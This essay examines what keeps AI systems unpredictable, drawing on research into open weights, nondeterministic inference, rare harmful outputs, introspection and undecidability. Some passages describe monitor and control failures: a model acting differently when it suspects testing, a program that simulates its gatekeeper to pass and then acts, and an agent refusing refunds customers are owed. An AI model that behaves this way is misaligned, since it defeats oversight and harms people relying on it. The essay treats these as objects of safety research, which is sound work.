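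These programs are artificial, and the theorem doesn't rule out hiding Alice's method. Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs have the same length and the same table, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which of them a scrambled version came from. For example, one version of the factoring agent tries primes upwards and another tries them downwards. If both programs had the same length, Anna couldn't tell from the scrambled text which one she had. (The scrambled versions would also have to take equally long to run, or the time would give the answer away.)

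This kind of obfuscation hides whatever at least one equally long program with the same table would hide. It can't hide what every such program reveals, so it offers Alice no guarantee unless one of them could replace Bob's program without revealing her method.

Researchers found the first plausible way to do this in 2013, but an early implementation turned a circuit of 16 simple logic gates into 31 gigabytes. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) proved that a construction is secure if four widely studied problems are hard enough. Quantum computers would break that construction. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) reports that it is still an open question whether any version can withstand them, and that many of the new assumptions behind the proposed replacements have turned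 out to be false. The podcast Zero Knowledge describes the technique as still far from practical.

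## If a model's weights are available, what still prevents prediction?

Some AI companies publish their models' weights and the code that runs them. Like someone with an obfuscated program, a person who downloads one of these models can run it but can't see how it works, although nobody scrambled the model on purpose. People often argue that such a model is transparent, and therefore predictable, because anyone can read every number in it and run it on any input.

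Suppose Elena downloads a language model, a network that continues a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A shop uses the same model to answer its customers, and Elena wants to predict the replies. Unlike Clara, she can finish the computation for a single reply in seconds.

### Kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of knowledge about a program. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the input data and the hardware.

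Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others. For example, cosmologists knew what two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, should calculate, but found errors in the code only when they compared the packages' results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer on a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody could discover this by reading the code.

Functional and structural transparency are both about the procedure, and run transparency is mostly about the observations. This match is only approximate, because someone with the code has the procedure even if she can't name the algorithm, and hardware can count as part of the procedure or as an input, depending on how we define the procedure.

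Creel's scheme also has no separate category for an unfinished computation. Clara has all three kinds of transparency and still can't predict the turn. Creel does acknowledge in a footnote that some programs' outputs may be impossible to predict without completing the computation.

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity. A company or government may keep a program secret. The person examining it may not know how to read code. Or a learned program may combine so many variables that even experts can't follow it in human terms.

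Secrecy can hide the program, the inputs or both. Publishing the weights removes only part of that secrecy, since Elena still can't see the shop's instructions to the model or the customers' messages. Being unable to read code isn't one of the three obstacles, because someone who can't read a program can still run it and look at the output. Burrell's last kind of opacity seems closest to not having done the computation, but it doesn't stop Elena from predicting a single reply, because her computer can do the arithmetic even if nobody can explain the result.

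Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that opacity can mean a property of an AI system or the situation of the person trying to understand it. The three obstacles always concern the person's situation. The turn on Clara's card is unknown to Clara but not to the person who multiplied the primes. So whether a model with public weights is predictable depends on who is predicting it and what else they have.

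### Does holding the weights count as knowing the procedure?

On one view, Elena already has the whole procedure and lacks only computation, because the weights and the code fix an output for every input. If the network contains some neat algorithm, that algorithm follows from the weights, so she could find it by thinking, without learning anything new about the world, as Clara could find her prime.

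On the other view, a compact description that people can understand gives us further knowledge. Creel grants that someone with a network's weights and an image could predict how the network will classify the image by tracing the responses of thousands of neurons. But this person still wouldn't know how the network arrives at its classifications in general, or why another network classifies images differently. Creel therefore says such a network lacks functional transparency.

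Suppose Elena receives a network with a million weights that behaves exactly like the factoring agent, but nobody tells her what it does. She could run it on any cards she likes for years without being sure that it will turn left on every multiple of 3. If someone tells her that it finds the smaller prime and looks at the last digit, she can immediately conclude that it will.

The two views agree about what Elena can do. In ordinary information theory, the description gives her no new information, but it can give her a lot of usable information. It is a shortcut that she might not find even with the weights.

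It is unclear whether large networks have descriptions much shorter than their weights. A network that has memorized millions of unrelated facts may not. Some small networks do. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network adds two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 113. The network turns the numbers into angles and adds them by rotating around a circle. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found that some networks learn a different method for this kind of addition.

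*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, treats what it means to understand a network as an open question. Several descriptions may explain the same behaviour, and an intuitive explanation may fit a network's outputs without matching what happens inside it. Someone who applies such an explanation to new inputs is, like Anna, extrapolating a rule from the cases she has seen. Elena has the weights, so she can at least test the explanation on any input she can think of.

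An explanation can also change how predictable a system feels without making people better at predicting it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict the outputs of a program that classified the sentiment of texts. Explaining the program's outputs changed how predictable people said it was, but not how often they predicted it correctly. When the program was made more random, people predicted it less accurately but didn't rate it as less predictable. The participants were ordinary users reading explanations of individual outputs, so the result doesn't rule out that a full account of an algorithm could still help an expert.

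### Eighty answers to the same question

Elena's predictions can fail even if she knows the exact text the shop's model receives. Language models usually choose each token at random, according to the probabilities the model calculates. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. The same prompt should then always produce the same reply, but on most commercial services the replies can still differ.

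In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the main reason a model can give different replies to the same prompt at temperature zero. The lab gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, ending with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

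The replies then diverged further. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so someone who predicted it every time would have got the full text right in 7.8% of cases, although the first 102 tokens would always have been correct.

The differences start with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If we add 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtract 10²⁰, the computer gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If we subtract 10²⁰ from itself first and then add 0.1, it gives 0.1. A network adds up a huge number of terms, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in a total can change which one is more probable, and so change the text that every later token depends on.

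The order of addition can change between identical requests, but Thinking Machines Lab's researchers say the operations a language model uses to produce text don't normally depend on which processor finishes first. When they repeated one large multiplication on the same data 1,000 times, on a chip with many processors working in parallel, they got exactly the same result every time. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* instead attributes the change to the arbitrary order in which the parts of a large parallel computer do their work. If this were the main reason, even someone who knew everything the server had received couldn't predict the reply.

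Their explanation is that servers handle many users' requests in a batch. The batch size affects how the server divides up its sums, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. The server gives identical replies if it receives an identical set of requests. But each user sees only her own request, so the number of other people using the service is a hidden input.

The researchers then rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The weights and the prompt hadn't changed, so neither had caused the variation. Elena could also handle a hidden input like this by getting the server's log of requests. The rewritten operations make the log unnecessary, just as Boris wouldn't need to see his card if every card in the pack led to a right turn.

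The fix makes the model somewhat slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown, about 34%, with other software.

Elena might still get a different reply on her own computer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of graphics processors also affect a model's replies. The effect is larger for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because an early rounding difference can change the reasoning that follows. To reproduce the shop's replies exactly, Elena would need to know its hardware as well as its requests.

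### One output in a million

Elena may also want to know whether the model will ever give a certain reply, such as a dangerous one. Suppose she knows exactly how to draw random inputs of the kind that interest her, and the model gives the reply on one in a million of them. If she tries n inputs, the chance that she never sees it is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

If a model gives a particular reply on one input in a million, someone with the model's weights must run it on about three million random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing that reply at least once. With one million inputs, the chance is only 63%. If the reply appears on one input in a billion, they need about three billion inputs for the same 95% chance.

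Elena has the weights and the rule for drawing inputs, which together determine this probability, but computing it would take too many runs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to estimate such probabilities with less computation. They used three very small language models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and jumbled pieces of Spanish. For each kind, they tried to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice.

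To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They chose tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, in which most of these tokens would probably not appear.

The best methods used *importance sampling*. For example, suppose a model gives a certain output only when its input contains a name that appears in one input in a million. A researcher can draw inputs from a mix in which the name appears half the time. She counts each run that gives the output as 0.000002, which is the name's real frequency divided by its frequency in the mix. If 500 of 1,000 runs give the output, her estimate of its real probability is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million.

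Importance sampling works only if the researcher can find inputs that cause the output. Wu and Hilton also tried analyzing the network's internal states. One method records these states on ordinary inputs and splits each state into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, which turns 65,536 states into about 4.3 billion combinations. Finally, it calculates how many of these combinations would produce the token. This method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling.

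Estimating the probability of an output can be easy even when searching for an input that produces it is impractical. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but if we treat the function as random, we can estimate the probability of that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶ without running it.

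Two years later, Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token, so it gave an estimate of zero. The method that recombines internal states tended to overestimate, because the two parts it recombines aren't independent.

Parulekar and Liu's own method first estimates how often the internal state gets part of the way towards producing the token, then how often such states get further, and so on. With nine stages, each passed by a tenth of the states, the final probability would be one in a billion, but each stage would need only a modest number of samples. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than the recombination method on two of the three models and about the same on the third.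 When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate, so someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer it.

These experiments used deterministic models and random inputs. A deployed model usually also chooses its tokens at random, so it can give a rare reply even if the prompt never changes. The weights and the prompt again determine the exact probability of a given kind of reply, but calculating it directly means adding up the probabilities of all replies of that kind. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token replies.

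Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking one reply per request can miss many of the requests a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

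Angell and colleagues then estimated these probabilities by sampling from a version of the model altered to give harmful replies more often, and correcting for the change. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested a related method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. In the tests where they could best check the answers, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. But on GPT-2 Small, 95% of its estimates for these events typically came only within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

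Both methods require access to the model's internals, so publishing the weights helps Elena here. But the models were small, and Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could check independently. If a complicated failure of a large model is too rare to observe, nobody can check an estimate of its probability in the same way.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request in harmless-looking ways could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore be far off for another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small sample of prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set was to produce a bad behaviour. They measured the probability of the behaviour for each sampled prompt and extrapolated the trend among the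 ten highest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

Jones and colleagues' method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in use. A model that can tell test prompts from real ones may behave differently on each. In November 2026 Anthropic said that its model's suspicion of being tested made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Having the weights doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the problem is which inputs the testers sampled.

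Some researchers hope to replace sampling with calculations based on a network's structure. Eric Neyman and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that for any way of estimating a network's behaviour, some structural method does at least as well. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, supported this idea with *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Its method estimates a network's average output without running the network on any inputs, and is more efficient than sampling. But the method is for wide, simple networks that haven't been trained, so their weights are still random. Training could give a network structure that is much harder to calculate with.

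### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

A predictor without the weights has to learn from the model's behaviour. Researchers can measure how much this predictor misses by comparing its predictions with the model's predictions about itself. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about what it would do, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term option, or what the second character of its reply would be. They then trained another model to answer the same questions about the first, using the same examples of the first model's behaviour.

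The model usually predicted its own behaviour better than another model did. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly roughly 49% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama's correctly 32% of the time. When Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour. These results held for simple questions, but the method failed on more complex tasks and on tasks too different from those in training.

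A model might correctly answer questions about how it would reply without knowing anything about its own procedure that outsiders can't learn from its behaviour. Binder and colleagues raise the possibility that it works out the beginning of the reply it would give and then answers the question about that. In that case it predicts itself by running its procedure, without having any description of it. Elena can do the same with the weights, and more reliably.

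Later experiments gave mixed results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open-weight models on questions about grammar and likely next words, and compared each model's answers with the probabilities it gave to the relevant sentences or words. If a model had special access to itself, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage.

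In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe what happens inside a network, such as what a certain internal feature responds to. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model could explain it, even when the other model was more capable.

A compact description of how a model makes its choices would be the most useful result for someone in Elena's position, because it would also cover choices nobody has tried. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could provide one. They trained models to choose between options such as apartments or loans, using random numbers to set how much each attribute mattered, for example an apartment's size or ceiling height. The models were never shown these numbers but could report them with some accuracy when asked,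 and practice made their reports more accurate, even for new kinds of choices. Plunkett and colleagues could check the reports because they had set the numbers, but Elena would have no such numbers for preferences that a model picks up in ordinary training.

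## Do undecidability, superior intelligence or readable code settle whether AI is predictable?

Elena could at least run the shop's model and see what it did. Some researchers argue from general principles that nobody can fully predict advanced AI systems, even with access to their code. Others expect AI agents to be easier to predict than people because we can read the agents' code.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives two arguments that AI is unpredictable. The first uses Rice's theorem (1953), which limits what programs can determine about other programs. The second is that nobody can predict an agent more intelligent than they are. Yampolskiy concludes that we can't "precisely and consistently predict" such an agent's specific actions, even if we know its goals, though we may still do better than chance.

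### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about what a program does. It covers any property that depends only on a program's table, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. "Turns left on card 21" is such a property, but "is ten lines long" isn't, because it describes the program's text. Henry Rice proved that for any property of this kind, no checking program can correctly determine whether a program has it in every case.

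The proof shows that such a checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing had proved impossible. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program turns left on card 21. To find out whether some program T ever stops, we write a new program that first runs T and then follows the factoring rule. If T stops, the new program turns left on 21, because 21 is 3 × 7. If T runs forever, the new program never turns. So we could use the checker's answer for the new program to determine whether T stops.

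Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the same construction for harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Their program runs T and then harms people, so a method that could always tell whether a program will do harm would also solve the halting problem. They conclude that no algorithm can contain every superintelligent machine, where containing a machine means stopping it if it would do harm and letting it run otherwise.

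The checker in these arguments has the program's full text, its input and no time limit, and lacks only the result of a computation. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper in this position, which has to decide from a program's code whether to let it run, and calls the remaining obstacle "computational, not informational".

But Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs. Every checker fails on some program, but another checker may succeed on that program. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this about the halting problem. Anyone who reads the factoring rule can prove that the agent turns left on every multiple of 3. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the proof has to work for only one program.

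Alfonseca and colleagues argue that methods for verifying software don't help with superintelligence, because they work only for restricted kinds of programs, while a superintelligent machine would have to be able to simulate any program. But what a machine can simulate doesn't determine what it does with the results. For example, a computer that can run any program will never show a letter if its only output is a display limited to digits.

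They also write that in practice, any method for recognizing harmful machines will have some error rate, however small. This applies to a method that has to judge every program, but one that can reject whatever it can't judge need never approve a harmful program. Pérez-Acle gives the example of the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

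### Programs with a time limit

Rice's theorem also depends on programs that can run forever. If a program has to turn within T steps, we can find out which way it turns on a card by running it for T steps. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that if a program's running time and number of states are both limited, we can settle such questions by checking every case.

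Pérez-Acle uses the method behind the time hierarchy theorem to prove that a gatekeeper that is always right must spend about the whole time limit checking some programs. In one demonstration, the limit was 1,024 steps and the gatekeeper simulated the first 512 steps of each program. A program written to defeat it ran the gatekeeper on its own code, got the verdict "permitted", and performed the forbidden action at step 515.

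Few programs behave like this by accident. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% of them performed the forbidden action. Among the longest of these, a test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 128-step test missed none, whatever their length. But random programs are a poor guide to AI systems, because neither training nor an attacker chooses instructions at random.

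Some programs are hard to check even though their behaviour doesn't depend on the checker. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which Pérez-Acle lists as an open problem, implies that it never will. The program passed every test of up to a million steps, but no test with a limited number of steps can show that it is safe. A proof of the conjecture would show this, just as Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, settled the output of Soares's program.

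### Systems built to stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no method can check every AI system, and they propose building systems that always finish running. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), points out that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If every input is L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ of them. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters.

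Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. They assume we have a *judge*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a fixed reply that the judge accepts. We then know that the judge accepts everything the system outputs, without having predicted any of it.

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) correctly says that no method can check, for arbitrary programs, whether an AI agent will stay within a refund limit. But a shop can have its payment system reject any refund above the limit. The limit then holds whatever the model does, as long as the few lines of code that compare the two amounts work. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that the guarantees of verification systems "can never be total". That is true of a system that has to judge every program, but the shop can still have a guarantee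 that covers every refund.

Somebody still has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty. If the payment system checks each refund separately, for example, the agent could pay the same customer twice while staying within the limit. An agent can also call a language model endlessly even if the model finishes every reply, and a judge that checks one reply at a time doesn't check the combined effect of the replies. Melo and colleagues suggest stopping the agent after a fixed number of rounds, which makes its behaviour decidable but not necessarily acceptable.

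Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replied that building systems to halt shifts the difficulty without removing it. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle but can take far too long, as it would for chess, which has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. No algorithm can determine whether a safety property holds in all possible finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita thinks this matters for an AI that rewrites itself, because a certificate for one version doesn't cover the next. For some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can always determine whether the next change will preserve a given property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting guarantee.

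This conclusion goes too far. Suppose the shop replaces its model every week but keeps the same payment system. The agent's behaviour keeps changing, but it never pays a refund above the limit. The same would be true of an AI that could rewrite everything except its filter. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a loss of generality, which is fair, but this AI loses only the ability to change its filter.

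### Predicting a stronger chess player

Yampolskiy's other argument goes back to the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) discussed what would happen once machines surpassed human intelligence. Yampolskiy quotes Vinge's remark that science fiction writers who tried to imagine such a future felt "an opaque wall" across it.

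*Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment, applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves, so a weaker player can't know this. Yampolskiy generalizes the argument into a proof that no person can predict a superintelligence's decisions. Someone who could predict them could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

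Suppose Fiona, who plays chess badly, is watching an engine whose code is public. The engine has no random element and examines exactly 100 million positions before each move. Fiona can see the board, so she knows the program and its inputs and lacks only the computation. Working through the program by hand at one position a minute, she would need about 190 years to predict a single move. With a copy running on a fast enough laptop, she could predict it in seconds. She could then win games by copying the engine's moves, but she would still play badly without the laptop.

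Arbital allows for this by limiting the principle to predictions made "without machine aid". A reader commented on the page that someone could do Deep Blue's calculations on paper, so the principle also needs a time limit. Yampolskiy's proof includes neither condition, so it shows at most that Fiona and her laptop together can choose moves as well as the engine.

A predictor may also know the answer without having to solve the problem. The dealer who made Clara's card started with the primes, so she can predict an agent that is far better at factoring than she is. Someone who composes a chess puzzle by working backwards from checkmate may likewise know a move she could never have found from the board.

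An agent doesn't need superior ability to be unpredictable. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI could be less competent than people overall and still surprise them by searching among options that people find hard to explore. Greater ability can even make an agent easier to predict. If only one move wins a chess game, a strong engine will probably find it, while a beginner might play anything.

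### Knowing who will win

Fiona may have no idea what the engine will play next and still be almost certain that it will beat her. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict the arrival because he knows that his friend wants to get there in time, plans well enough and knows the city.

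Fiona's two forecasts don't fit together as ordinary probability theory requires. Suppose the engine has 20 possible first moves, she gives each a probability of 5%, and she makes similar guesses in every later position. Suppose a second program picks its moves at random, using Fiona's probabilities. In any position, she makes the same forecast for both programs, but she expects the random one to be much easier to beat. If she were logically omniscient, making the same forecasts in every position would give her the same chance of winning against either program. She can expect different results only because she hasn't worked out what her guesses about single moves imply for the whole game.

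Fiona has to know the engine's goal to predict the result. The engine's code may include a rule for scoring positions, but a large language model's weights contain no readable statement of its aims, and its behaviour alone isn't enough to determine them. She could also predict the result without knowing what will happen along the way. Yudkowsky's friend, for example, might drive through several red lights before arriving. Yampolskiy makes the same point about AI systems, which could reach a desirable goal in many ways that have harmful side effects.

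Fiona can predict more of the engine's moves with more time or a faster computer, provided she has the other information she needs. If the engine thinks until its clock runs out, the number of positions it examines depends on its processor's speed, so she needs to know that speed. To predict a whole game, she also needs to know what the opponent will play.

Greater intelligence wouldn't give a predictor those facts. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* uses the example of weather, which is *chaotic*, meaning that small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially. After about ten days, detailed forecasts are worse than guesses based on past climate records. A superintelligence with the same measurements couldn't recover the missing detail by thinking longer.

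### Proving something about every move

Fiona can also prove things about the engine's moves without knowing what they will be. Suppose the engine lists the legal moves and then picks one. If Fiona proves that the list-making code is correct, she knows the engine won't make an illegal move in any position, and she doesn't have to repeat any of its search.

In 2015 MIRI published a report on how an AI system could use proofs like this to reason about a more capable successor. The first system can't work out the successor's actions in detail, so it has to reason about them in general terms. For example, it might prove that the successor checks every action against a certain condition before taking it. Arbital describes this as mentioning actions only inside *quantifiers*, phrases such as "for every action". The report says real systems are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs, but calls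 such proofs the best available model of this kind of abstract reasoning.

A short proof is possible when a small part of the program enforces the property, as a chess engine's list of legal moves ensures that it plays only legal moves. There is no such proof that the engine never loses its queen by mistake, because that depends on how well it evaluates positions. The most important properties of an AI system may also lack short proofs.

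### Agents that read each other's code

The argument that AI agents will be predictable starts from the fact that code determines what they do. Kovařík and colleagues wrote in 2024 that others can reliably predict an AI agent "in certain cases" by examining its code or running a copy. A stronger claim would be that agents who can read each other's code will know what the others will do.

An agent that can read another's code knows its program, which Anna did not, and sometimes that is enough to predict what it will do. If Alice can see in a few lines that Bob's robot always cooperates, she needs to know nothing else. But she couldn't rely on the robot that cooperated five times in six, even though she knew its whole program, because she couldn't see the random draw. She would have the same problem if the robot consulted a private database before deciding.

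Even with all the inputs, Alice may find the prediction too expensive. Kovařík and colleagues treat the cost of simulation as fixed, but note that Bob might be able to influence it. He can make the robot's design harder to analyse if he wants to exploit Alice, or make it simpler, or even pay her to study it, if he wants her trust. Payment wouldn't completely solve the problem, because she would be tempted to keep some of the money and do a less careful job.

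When two agents can read each other's code, each may also react to what it finds. Two programs that simulate each other may never finish, and if one is designed to match the other's move and the second to differ, there may be no pair of definite moves to predict. Programs that search for proofs can sometimes avoid this endless loop, but they typically prove only one useful fact, such as that the other program will cooperate with them.

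An agent may need to know only one fact. For example, if Alice can verify that her money will go into an account the robot can't empty without her signature, she can lend it without predicting whether the robot will try to steal it.

### Code, logs or computation

For many decisions, it doesn't matter which obstacle prevents a prediction. If a hospital can't foresee what an AI system will prescribe, a doctor should check the prescriptions, whether the reason is a secret program, missing patient records or a calculation that takes too long. A filter on a system's outputs also works the same way whatever made them hard to predict. Yampolskiy concludes that we can make AI safer but never completely safe, and a single permanent obstacle would be enough to stop us from foreseeing everything an AI will do.

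Anyone who wants to make an agent predictable needs to know why it can't be predicted now. Suppose the shop's agent sometimes refuses refunds customers are owed, and a regulator wants to predict when. If the shop has kept the agent's program secret, disclosing it would let the regulator test it on any request.

If the program is public but the refusals depend on earlier messages or on how many requests the server is handling, the shop needs to log those inputs so that the regulator can reproduce past refusals. She can predict future ones only if she also knows what inputs the agent will receive, or has reason to think they will resemble those in the log.

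She might instead have the program and a complete description of the possible inputs, but refusals might occur in only one case in a million. Publishing more code or keeping more logs would then help her little. Like Elena looking for a rare reply, she needs either millions of runs or a shortcut.

Choosing the wrong remedy can do harm, because the logs may contain customers' private messages and the code may help people cheat the shop. If the regulator already has every input and lacks only computing time, collecting more messages would reduce customers' privacy without improving her forecast. If the shop changes the agent whenever she publishes a forecast, her forecasts may keep failing even if she has the code, the logs and unlimited computing time, unless she keeps them to herself or finds one that stays true after the shop has read it.
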